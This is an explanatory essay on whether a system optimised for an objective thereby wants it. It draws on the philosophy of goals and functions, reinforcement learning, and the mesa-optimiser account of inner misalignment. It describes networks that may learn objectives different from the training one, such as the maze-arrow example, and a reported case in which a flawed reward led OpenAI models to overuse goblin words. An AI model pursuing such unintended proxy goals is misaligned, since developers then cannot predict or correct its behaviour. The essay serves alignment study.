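# Does Being Optimised for an Objective Give a System Goals?

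## Being optimised, optimising and wanting: three different things

Natural selection shapes organs, training algorithms shape neural networks, and competition shapes firms. Each process repeatedly keeps or strengthens whatever scores better on some measure. This is called *optimisation pressure*. The measure (reproductive success for an organism, profit for a firm) is the *selection criterion*, and the result is an *optimised system*. People often describe such systems as if the criterion had become their own goal, saying that an animal wants to spread its genes or that a chatbot wants high ratings from its users. Sometimes this is only shorthand, but at other times, especially in arguments about advanced AI, it is a serious prediction about what the system will do next.

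Which of these has a goal: a bottle cap, a liver or a route planner? The cap is well shaped to keep water in a bottle, and the liver is well shaped to keep its owner alive. The route planner, like the one in a phone, takes a map and two addresses and searches for a short way between them.

Removing a thing and seeing what gets worse is not a reliable way to identify its goal. By that test, a bottle cap has the goal of keeping water in, because the water spills without it. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used the bottle cap and the liver to challenge definitions of this sort. (Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, came up with the bottle cap example in a conversation with Filan.) The liver is the more awkward case for the test. A person without a working liver could not earn money, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make its owner richer.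 The test therefore implies that the liver is optimising its owner's bank balance, which is absurd.

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint argues that the cap is not an optimiser because it corrects nothing. If a water molecule is put outside the bottle, the cap has no tendency to bring it back. He rejects the question about the liver as badly put. A person working for money will get round all sorts of obstacles, and could not do so without a liver. But Flint thinks that asking whether the liver is the part that does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

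*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a different distinction, between what a system is "optimized to do", which it calls the system's purpose, and what the system "optimizes for", which it calls the system's goal. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, since somebody or something optimised it, but it may not have a goal. The paper defines an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents internally.

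The route planner passes easily because it has candidate routes, a rule that adds up their lengths, and a procedure for finding the shortest. The cap has none of these. A human designer did the searching, looking through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues do not discuss livers, but they think plants are not trying to achieve anything and merely carry out rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. A liver presumably belongs in the same class. Flint would disagree about the plants, because a tree cut at the base of its trunk grows back, and he counts that sort of recovery as optimisation whether or not there is an intention behind it. "Goal" has a thin meaning in this usage, since the route planner has one and nobody supposes that it cares whether it finds the shortest route.

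### How training shapes a network

Most of the disputed cases are neural networks, so it helps to know roughly how training works. The basic method, *gradient descent*, is easiest to see with a single number. Flint's example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess, 1.0, and scores the guess by a formula: square it, subtract two, and square the result. A perfect guess scores zero, and 1.0 scores one. The program then calculates the slope of the score at that point, to find out whether a slightly larger or a slightly smaller guess would do better. At 1.0 the slope is minus 4, which means larger is better, and with a step size of one thousandth the guess moves up to 1.004. After a couple of thousand such steps it has settled at 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 halfway through, the program still ends in the same place. (A negative number may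 send it to minus 1.414, whose square is two as well.)

A procedure that searches for a better number is an optimiser, but the number it improves, such as 1.414, is not, because it does not search for anything.

In machine learning, a neural network takes the place of the number. It consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the training algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes, so that it performs better. The *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs were, replaces the distance from two, and there may be billions of weights to adjust instead of one guess. Developers of a language model first train it on an enormous body of text and other data, a stage called pre-training, and then refine it in post-training.

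Post-training often includes *reinforcement learning*, which does not require a correct answer for the network to copy. The network produces an output or takes an action, a scoring rule returns a number called the *reward*, and the algorithm changes the weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely. These changes alter the network's *policy*, the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions.

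The usual language of reinforcement learning makes it easy to mistake a system's reward for its goal. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that receives reward from its environment and whose sole objective is to maximise the total over the long run. Such descriptions rest on the "reward hypothesis", that one can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count this hypothesis as one of the three dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. It concerns how to express a goal in numbers and does not establish what a particular trained network is trying to achieve.

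Sam Ringer's essay *Models don't get reward* argues against assuming that a system trained with reward must want reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward goes to the algorithm that changes the network's weights, and the network is only slightly altered. Many people picture a dog that sits, gets a biscuit and therefore sits again. Ringer instead describes someone who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do, kills the rest, and repeats this until a dog sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. The textbook picture and Ringer's are easier to reconcile than they look, because the textbook's "agent" includes the learning procedure as well as the policy. The breeding analogy is also imperfect, as a commenter under the essay warns, because it suggests a draw from all the networks that would score well, whereas gradient descent favours those at the bottom of a wide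 region of fairly good ones.

### Optimisers produced by optimisers

Unlike the number 1.414, a trained network is itself a procedure. It computes an output from an input, and that computation could be a search. For example, a network might predict the results of several plans and choose the one with the best predicted result. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, using a Greek word as the opposite of "meta", because the network sits one level below the algorithm that trained it. The training algorithm is the base optimiser, and its objective, such as low loss or high reward, is the base objective. The objective inside the network is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training found that led to good performance.

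The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the network as a whole, if its algorithm is of the right kind, and not to a smaller agent inside it. The section "Whether goal-directed behaviour needs goal-directed machinery" covers the conditions under which training produces such algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of an organism's genes through its own offspring and its relatives'. It produced human brains, which themselves search among plans, and some people use them to decide not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues describe the analogy as evocative but say it would not survive intense scrutiny.

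These distinctions depend on internal structure, even though behaviour is much easier to observe. One reason is that any object's behaviour maximises some objective. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so finding an objective that fits a system's behaviour is not useful by itself.

Hubinger gave another reason when Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2021). Take two networks that behave identically throughout training. One contains a search with an objective, and the other is a bundle of rules of thumb that happens to give the same outputs. No record of their behaviour in training can separate them, yet they may behave very differently in a new situation. The same goes for two searching networks with different objectives. Hubinger's example is a network trained on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. It may have learned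 to head for the exit or to head for the arrow. Put it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, and the two objectives lead to different places. (It may also turn out that the network cannot solve large mazes, in which case neither objective gets it anywhere.)

Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers understand very little of what goes on inside networks, so it might be easier to predict how a network will behave than what it will contain. Hubinger granted both points but replied that when two networks score equally well in training, their scores cannot explain why training produced one and not the other. He argued that the explanation has to lie in the biases of the training process, such as a bias towards simpler networks, and that studying those biases requires knowing what each candidate looks like inside.

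This is a good argument for caring about internals, but the definition is hard to apply. The 2019 paper concedes that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser and that the inner workings of networks are difficult to read, so it would be hard to tell whether a given network qualifies. The paper also assumes that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, though in a footnote it expresses some doubt about whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

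### Developers, training algorithm, trained system

A sentence such as "the AI is trying to maximise reward" can refer to at least three things. The first is the developers, who have aims in the everyday sense. They write or choose the selection criterion, and they may choose badly. The second is the training algorithm, which changes the weights according to that criterion. The third is the trained system, whose actions depend on its weights and its input. *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* adds that the researchers who design reinforcement learning methods are themselves agents who pursue high reward.

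A recent case from OpenAI illustrates the difference between the three. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, an article in The Decoder, reported that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. The developers wanted a conversational style, but the reward favoured creature words and the trained model produced them. Neither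 the developers' intentions nor the reward figures establish whether the model had anything one could call a goblin-related goal.

In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, Alex Turner argues that vocabulary should leave such questions open. Researchers habitually call a trained network an "agent", and Turner objects that doing so assumes an answer. He prefers "policy", which is accurate and neutral.

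The trained network is often only one part of what people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A claim about "the AI" may be about the model or the system. Eric Drexler develops this complication further in his 2019 account of system levels.

### The inference in four steps

With these distinctions in hand, one can write out the inference from "optimised for X" to "wants X", which people usually make in a single breath:

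1. Some process selected the system for X.
2. So the system reliably produces X.
3. So something in the system represents X and pursues it.
4. So the system wants X.

Step 1 is a claim about the system's history, and step 2 is a claim about what the system does now, including in conditions the selection process never covered. "How selection shapes a system without giving it the selection criterion" tests whether step 2 follows from step 1.

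Step 3 is about what is inside the system. "Whether goal-directed behaviour needs goal-directed machinery" covers whether a system could reliably produce X without such machinery, and "Measuring goals from behaviour" is about how much an observer can infer about a system's goals from what it does. A system that does pursue something might not be pursuing X, and "What reward-trained models turn out to pursue" covers the experiments on that point.

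Step 4 depends on what wanting requires, and accounts of this differ so much that the section "What it takes to have a goal" has to come first. The word "it" is also ambiguous, because a firm or a market may be what is selected while its members are the ones pursuing goals. This problem is covered in "Optimised wholes and the goals of their parts".

Not everyone who expects AI systems to want things relies on all four steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the *Resources for Chapter 3* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that building AIs capable of sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. By "want" they mean that the AI behaves as though it wants things, in that it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. This definition removes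 most of the gap between step 2 and step 4, provided that the system produces X by steering around obstacles and not in the way a bottle cap does.

They expect such behaviour because the tasks are hard. On another page of the site, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they argue that an AI able to cure ageing would probably have to be dogged and strategic, so companies that train for ever harder problems will end up training for drive as well. But they do not conclude that the drive will aim at the training target. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* likewise argues that pursuing a target X through many real-world obstacles takes something that looks like wanting from the outside, but that this need not be a want for X. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and together those wants led them to have many descendants, until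 people invented birth control. So one can accept that a system wants *something* because of how it was trained and still reject step 4 as written. "Whether training for tasks produces drives such as self-preservation" examines that version of the argument.

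## What it takes to have a goal

Philosophers disagree about what wanting is, and so about whether a system that pursues X also wants X. On some accounts, the answer depends only on what the system does. On others, it depends on how the system came to be that way, on how well an observer can predict it by assuming it has a goal, or on what is inside it. A system's history is decisive on some of these accounts and irrelevant on others, so they also differ on whether selection alone could ever be enough to give a system a goal.

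### Feedback and persistence

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. He and Bigelow then wrote a short paper on the subject with Arturo Rosenblueth of Harvard Medical School.

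*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) counts behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as aiming at a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. The definition does not cover all machines. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement does not work towards a final condition, and a gun will fire at random just as well as at a target. A target-seeking torpedo is different, because the gap between its course and the target controls what it does next, and its corrections shrink the gap. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires this kind of control, called negative feedback, although they also mention a frog that strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to guide the strike once it has started.

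A thermostat passes this test. It compares the temperature of the room with its setting, turns the heating on when the room is too cold, and leaves it on for longer if someone opens a window. Who made it and why does not matter, since the same parts put together in the same way by accident would have the same goal. Clockmakers spent centuries keeping the better designs, but clocks still have no goal in this sense, so selection is not enough to give a system one.

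The philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed behaviour as plastic and persistent. Plastic means that the system can reach the outcome from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent means that, within limits, it adjusts when something threatens to push it off course. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* takes up a standard example, the system that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90%. After a long drink the kidneys remove water faster, and after heavy sweating the muscles release more water into the blood.

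But a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it returns there after being flicked. Hardly anyone thinks the marble has the goal of being at the bottom. Nagel saw that if we said it did, nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the concept would no longer distinguish anything.

Nagel therefore added further conditions, and Bedau tests versions of them on pendulums, which come back to rest much as a marble does. One version requires a goal-directed system to depend on at least two independent variables. A pendulum meets this condition if its weight hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Another version requires two independent forces that restore the system, and a pendulum with a steel weight and a magnet beneath it has those. Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and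 correction must come from the system's own structure and not just from the laws of nature. A steam engine meets this condition, because nothing keeps its speed steady if someone disconnects the governor. But the marble meets it too, because nothing brings it back if someone smashes the bowl. Requiring a complicated chain of causes does not help, because one can complicate a pendulum without limit, and Bedau ends up describing one whose rubber band changes length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

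Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble in another way. They count only active behaviour as purposeful, and behaviour is active only if the object itself supplies the energy. The marble gets its energy from whoever pushed it up the side. However, they also class a bird's soaring flight, which uses outside energy, as passive. An eagle gliding towards a rabbit surely has a goal, so this seems the wrong place to draw the line.

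Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its being at the bottom of the bowl is of no value to anyone. He imagines a creature with a marble and bowl in its body as an organ of balance. The marble rolls just as before, but now this benefits the creature, and it seems right to call the marble part of a goal-directed system. This account handles the marble well but gives odd results in other cases. A target-seeking torpedo left over from a forgotten war may be of no value to anyone, yet if it steers towards a passing fishing boat, it still seems to have the goal of hitting it.

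Behaviour also leaves open *which* goal a system has. A thermostat keeps both the room and its own sensor at 20 degrees, and the difference shows only when something such as a nearby lamp heats the sensor separately. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, regards this ambiguity as the basic weakness of purely behavioural accounts. He also mentions a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The salmon has a goal, but there is no final state for its behaviour to settle into.

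### Functions that come from selection

The goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water during the day. He thought experiments with artificial light would show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Its function, on his account, is to keep their oxygen supply steady, since it normally varies with sunlight. Okasha says that Wright got some of the biology wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be something such as avoiding predators. But he accepts that the plankton steer by one thing while selection favoured another that usually goes with it. He adds that if the benefit is a *consequence* of reaching the goal, then reaching the goal also helped the animals' ancestors to survive, and one could just as well call that the function.

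According to Wright, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise, so their function is to pump blood. But this definition counts too many effects as functions. Boorse, another philosopher, described a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. The leak is still there because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function.

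Ruth Millikan and others tie functions more closely to a history of selection. On Millikan's account, roughly, the function of a heart is whatever earlier hearts did that explains why animals went on having hearts. This accounts for malfunction, which is hard to explain on behavioural accounts, because a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Its drawback is that nothing can have a function when it first appears. *Rethinking Biological Functions* objects that a new trait which helps bacteria to survive seems to have a function immediately, and that a newly invented gadget can have one even though evolution never selected it.

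Selection does confer a purpose of a sort, but Okasha points out that although we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, we can't sensibly ask what their goal is. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, makes a similar point about the heart, which can do its job well or badly, by a standard that comes from its history, without being an agent. He thinks that trained networks acquire functions much as organs do, because training preserves the weights that have the right effects and changes those that do not. A spam filter can acquire the function of catching spam in this way, but that isn't enough to make it want to catch spam.

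### Learning, wanting and Swampman

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning by the individual turns a mere function into something more like thought and desire. For example, a bird might learn to eat red pellets. Seeing a red pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. In Butlin's summary, the pecking is an action because an internal state correlates with something in the environment, the animal learns to behave in a certain way when in that state, and it learns this partly *because* of the correlation. The state now causes the pecking because of what it indicates, so Dretske was willing to say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

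Dretske explained wants by the same process. He took a want to be an internal state that makes some result rewarding. Hunger makes food rewarding, so a hungry animal learns whichever movements bring food. Hunger comes to cause those movements because they brought food, and that is why it is a want *for food*.

This excludes the thermostat and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season and cause the change, but the plant did not learn to do this. Daniel Dennett objected that it was unclear why learning should matter so much, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connections. Dretske's reason for requiring learning was that selection explains why plants of this kind exist, but not why this particular plant does what it does, whereas the bird's own past explains its behaviour. Butlin adds that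 an agent should have some independence from the information that went into making it. On this account, being the product of selection is not enough for a system to want anything, though evolution strongly influences what an animal finds rewarding.

That leaves the question of what the animal has learned to want. In the usual models of learning, reward has to be both the signal that updates the animal's expectations and what the animal is trying to get. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in a talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, that nothing in us can be both. If people want the signal, then science and love are only indirect ways of triggering it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that does so directly. If reward is instead the achievement of goals that people already have, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish, the problem is that people acquire such goals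 by learning, and learning already requires something to aim at.

De Font-Reaulx's proposed solution is that reward signals are evidence of value, much as retinal signals are evidence of distance. A retinal signal changes one's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the signal. Similarly, someone who knows that a pleasant feeling comes from a rigged button can discount it like an optical illusion. If this is right, a creature can acquire all its wants through reward without wanting reward itself.

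Accounts that rely on history have a well-known difficulty. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning it into an exact duplicate of him. This Swampman goes to Davidson's house, appears to recognise his friends and sits down to write a philosophy article. It has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's account its heart has no function, and on Dretske's account it does not want to finish the article, although on a behavioural account it does.

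Defenders of the historical accounts have mostly accepted this result. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. It could presumably become one fairly soon, since it would start learning at once. David Papineau has replied that a theory of this kind is like the theory that water is H2O. It concerns what wants actually are, so an imaginary thing that merely resembles them is no counterexample. These replies are consistent, but they show how little the historical accounts help with prediction, since anyone who needs to know what Swampman will do next should assume that it wants whatever Davidson wanted.

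### The intentional stance

Someone playing a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, or by following its program line by line, but both would take far too long. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and goals if this stance predicts its behaviour reliably and better than rival descriptions do, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

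By this standard a heart has no goal, since a cardiologist gains nothing by assuming that it wants to pump. A thermostat is a borderline case. We can predict it by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but "it switches on below 20" predicts it just as well. A system's history matters only indirectly. Selection often produces things that the intentional stance predicts well, such as rabbits, but Swampman, which has no history of selection, would also qualify. And we predict a rabbit best by assuming that it wants grass and safety, not descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs will "want" things in a sense close to Dennett's.

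Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures might qualify and that the view does not require consciousness. Some people find it too generous for that reason. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure version, on which being interpretable in this way is enough, from a supplemented version that also requires certain background conditions. One motive for adding conditions is that some pure versions might attribute beliefs and desires to thermometers.

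The usual objection to Dennett's idea is that it makes goals depend on the observer. Xu and Rivera (2024), who build a formal measure on the idea in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take it to mean that there is roughly no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Human observers are also not very reliable, since Okasha cites psychological studies suggesting that people have an inbuilt tendency, from a young age, to see purposes where there are none. And if a goal is only an aid to prediction, there would seem to be no goals for a being that could predict everything from physics.

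Dennett replied in a 1991 paper, *Real Patterns*. One can always describe a picture made of black and white dots by listing every dot. If a shorter description will do, such as "five black squares in a row, with a few dots wrong", the picture contains a pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Goals are patterns of this kind in behaviour. A Martian who predicted a share purchase atom by atom would get it right, but would miss that the buyer could have placed the same order by phone, by letter or through a friend. Which pattern to use does depend on the observer. Two people may describe the same behaviour with different goals and make different mistakes, and Dennett accepts that there may then be no further fact about which of them is right.

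This is a good answer to the charge that goals are invented. It is less helpful for choosing between two descriptions that have worked equally well so far but make different predictions about a new situation.

### Goals as representations

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* make detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it for a while on the way. Experiments show that the spider follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines, although it seems to scan the terrain before setting off and its route looks planned. Okasha takes the example from the psychologist Louise Barrett, and concludes that explaining the detour by the spider's beliefs and desires would make it harder to understand.

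Such cases suggest that having a goal depends on what produces the behaviour. In the version Okasha finds most promising, a process is goal-directed if an inner state represents the end state and this representation helps explain how the process gets there. For example, a system might compare a representation of the goal with its actual state and then change the actual state to match. The representation need not be conscious. This account explains the salmon in the dry river, since a fish can represent a stream that no longer exists. It also explains why a person who pursued something erratically and gave up halfway still had a goal.

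Okasha is not sure that the idea covers everything biologists have called goal-directed. A tadpole reliably develops into a frog, but it is controversial whether its genes *represent* a frog. If no shared mechanism turns up, he thinks we should conclude that these processes have little in common except that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim.

Students of animal behaviour have tried to turn this account into a test. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed that a rat pressing a lever for food is acting towards a goal only if its pressing changes when the food's value to it changes. A rat that keeps pressing after being conditioned to dislike the food is acting out of habit. Dickinson also required that the animal be able to learn which action produces the food when the experimenter changes the arrangement. He argued that rats meet both requirements. Okasha finds the second too strict,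 because an animal could act from something like a desire without understanding cause and effect that well.

On the representational account, too, selection is not enough to give a system a goal. Evolution or training may produce an inner state that represents a goal, or it may produce only a rule like the spider's rule about horizontal lines.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against *goal realism*, the view that a network has goals that are separate from its behaviour and explain it. The alternative is *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of a network's goals only summarises how it behaves. For a reductionist, a full description of what a network would do in every possible situation leaves no further question about what its goals are.

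This is a useful warning against assuming that every capable network has a separate part that stores its objective. Some systems do have one. When someone types a new destination into a route planner, the search works as before, but the route leads to the new place. We therefore have to check each system to find out whether its goal is a separate part. A reductionist can also accept that Hubinger's two maze networks have different goals, since they would behave differently in the larger maze, and can look inside them to find out beforehand which is which.

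### Which trained systems qualify?

Butlin uses Dretske's theory to decide which AI systems have goals, and finds that it includes too many. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, the network assigned a probability to every category, and the algorithm then adjusted the weights using the correct label. Some pattern of activity inside the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training linked this pattern to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions just as the bird does, but it performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing anything.

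What it cannot learn, according to Butlin, is to do one thing for the sake of another. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training method would not take account of such an effect anyway. He contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN receives the image on the screen, makes a move and observes the change in the score. It learns estimates, written Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow in total from taking action a in situation s. After each move it calculates an error:

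R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ is usually a little below one, so later rewards count for less. The algorithm then moves the old estimate in the direction of the error.

Suppose that picking up a key scores nothing but lets the system open a door, which scores 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each estimate changes by the full error. On the first run, the error for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the error for opening the door is 10. On the second run, the error for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Picking up the key now has an estimated value of 9, although it has never scored a point, and the system does it because of what it leads to.

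Butlin builds his definition on this. He counts a system as an agent with goals if and only if it meets two conditions. First, at least some of the time, it responds to different inputs in different ways because of a process that involves learning. Second, this process is sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to promote some form of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. Of the accounts here, Butlin's is the closest to the view that a system can have a goal simply because the right kind of process shaped it.

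Engineers often stop a system's learning once it plays well enough and then use it with a fixed policy. Under Butlin's definition, the system is still an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. A program that searches for the best course of action using a model supplied by its programmers is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. The route planner therefore has no goal by Butlin's definition, although it has an explicit one by Hubinger's.

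He also considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. On his account, the copy is not an agent, even if it behaves identically, because its training did not depend on what leads to what. The case is much like Swampman, except that an engineer could build this system. As with Swampman, whether the copy counts as an agent makes no difference to what either system will do next.

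Butlin's account is about the standards by which one can judge a system's behaviour. He says it does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal rather than out of habit. A frozen policy could have a goal in Butlin's sense and still fail Dickinson's test, by continuing to collect keys after the doors had become worthless. So even if Butlin is right, it does not follow that a system trained by reinforcement would pursue reward in circumstances unlike those of its training.

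For language models, the answer depends on the stage of training. On Butlin's account, a model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent, because its predictions in training did not affect the text that came next. He suggests that such a model could become part of an agent. A chatbot that could predict how a user would respond, judge which conversations were going well and choose its words accordingly would be acting instrumentally. Models later trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would presumably meet his conditions too.

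Interpretationists can judge whether a system has goals without first knowing the details of its training. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) asks whether language models merely pass on human content, as photocopiers do. A difficulty for that view is that models seem able to use new names to refer to new things. Beliefs, desires and intentions would easily explain this ability, and an interpretationist may be able to say that models have them. Goldstein and Lederman have since taken an interpretationist approach to the question of what ChatGPT wants. *AI Wellbeing* makes a stronger claim about language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. It concludes that they have beliefs and desires on every viable theory that identifies such states with certain dispositions, or with what makes best sense of behaviour.

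Others set stricter conditions for having a goal, or deny that language models meet the conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions, so a model might have the representations without the dispositions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that would give their words literal meaning.

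If a chatbot does want something, it may not be what training selected for. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if a human produced similar replies, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative answers. That is a desire about the conversation, not about predicting words or getting a high score.

It is also unclear what has the desire. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the things people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-desires, leaving open whether they are real agents with real desires. He argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the model or the hardware. If he is right, training shaped the model's weights, but the quasi-desires belong to something that began to exist when the user typed the first message.

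The table applies the main accounts to a heart, a thermostat, a game-playing network that has stopped learning, and a program that plans with a model its programmers gave it.

| What a goal requires | Heart | Thermostat | Frozen game-playing policy | Planning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and persistence | No, unless one includes the nerves that regulate it | Yes | Yes, if it corrects its play when something goes wrong | Only if it acts on its plan and revises it |
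| A history of selection or design | A function, but no goal | A function, but no goal | A function, but no goal | A function, but no goal |
| Learning by the individual (Dretske) | No | No | Yes, by his conditions for action | No |
| Learning that is sensitive to instrumental value | No | No | Yes | No |
| Predictability from the intentional stance (Dennett) | No | Barely | Yes, if assuming that it wants points predicts its play best | Yes |
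| An inner representation that steers behaviour | No | Perhaps, if its setting counts as one | It depends on what training put inside | Yes |

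## How selection shapes a system without giving it the selection criterion

Evolution shaped human eating habits, and its selection criterion was reproductive success. People who ate well left more descendants on average, so later generations inherited the hunger and the liking for sweet, salty and fatty food that had made their ancestors eat well. People feel hungry without thinking about descendants, and those who use contraception enjoy food as much as anyone else. Training with reward raises the same issue, and in that case we can write out the whole shaping process, including the arithmetic.

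### Organisms carry out adaptations

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a feature that exists because it helped earlier members of the species, or their relatives, to reproduce. Their example is a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, when most human adaptations took shape. Selection affected which mechanisms Susan inherited, but it cannot adjust what she does at breakfast.

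These mechanisms often amount to rules that do not refer to reproduction. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) suggests that one such rule is to eat if blood sugar is below some level and food is not too much trouble to find and prepare. Another governs sex change in the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that usually begins life as a female and turns into a male when it becomes the largest fish in its group. This rule helped earlier wrasses to reproduce, but to follow it a fish only needs some way of registering relative size.

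Some inherited mechanisms pursue goals. Tooby and Cosmides give "stay warm" and "protect your infant" as likely examples, but they are sure that no human mechanism represents maximum fitness as a goal. So evolution can produce a creature with many goals, none of which is the selection criterion.

The difference shows when the environment changes. Symons (1990) points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits people now, because calling something an adaptation is a claim about the past. Sweetness used to be a reliable sign of nutritious food, but people also like saccharin, which is sweet without being nutritious. Symons suggests that fast food may reveal more about human appetite than the diet of hunter-gatherers does, because it concentrates the sugar, salt and fat that people evolved to like.

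Symons also describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently encountered tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with more goods were more likely to find wives. Symons sees no reason to expect that smoking has a hidden fitness benefit, because the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them. A biologist who expects behaviour to maximise fitness would have to look for one.

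### Could an organism aim at fitness itself?

The biologist Austin Hughes disagreed, arguing in 1987 that people can read their social environment, work out with reasonable certainty which strategy would maximise their inclusive fitness, and adopt it. Paul Turke, following Richard Alexander, proposed that conscious planning is general enough to keep modern behaviour close to the fitness maximum. Some evidence supports them. As Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge, the human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, so people have on average reproduced very successfully.

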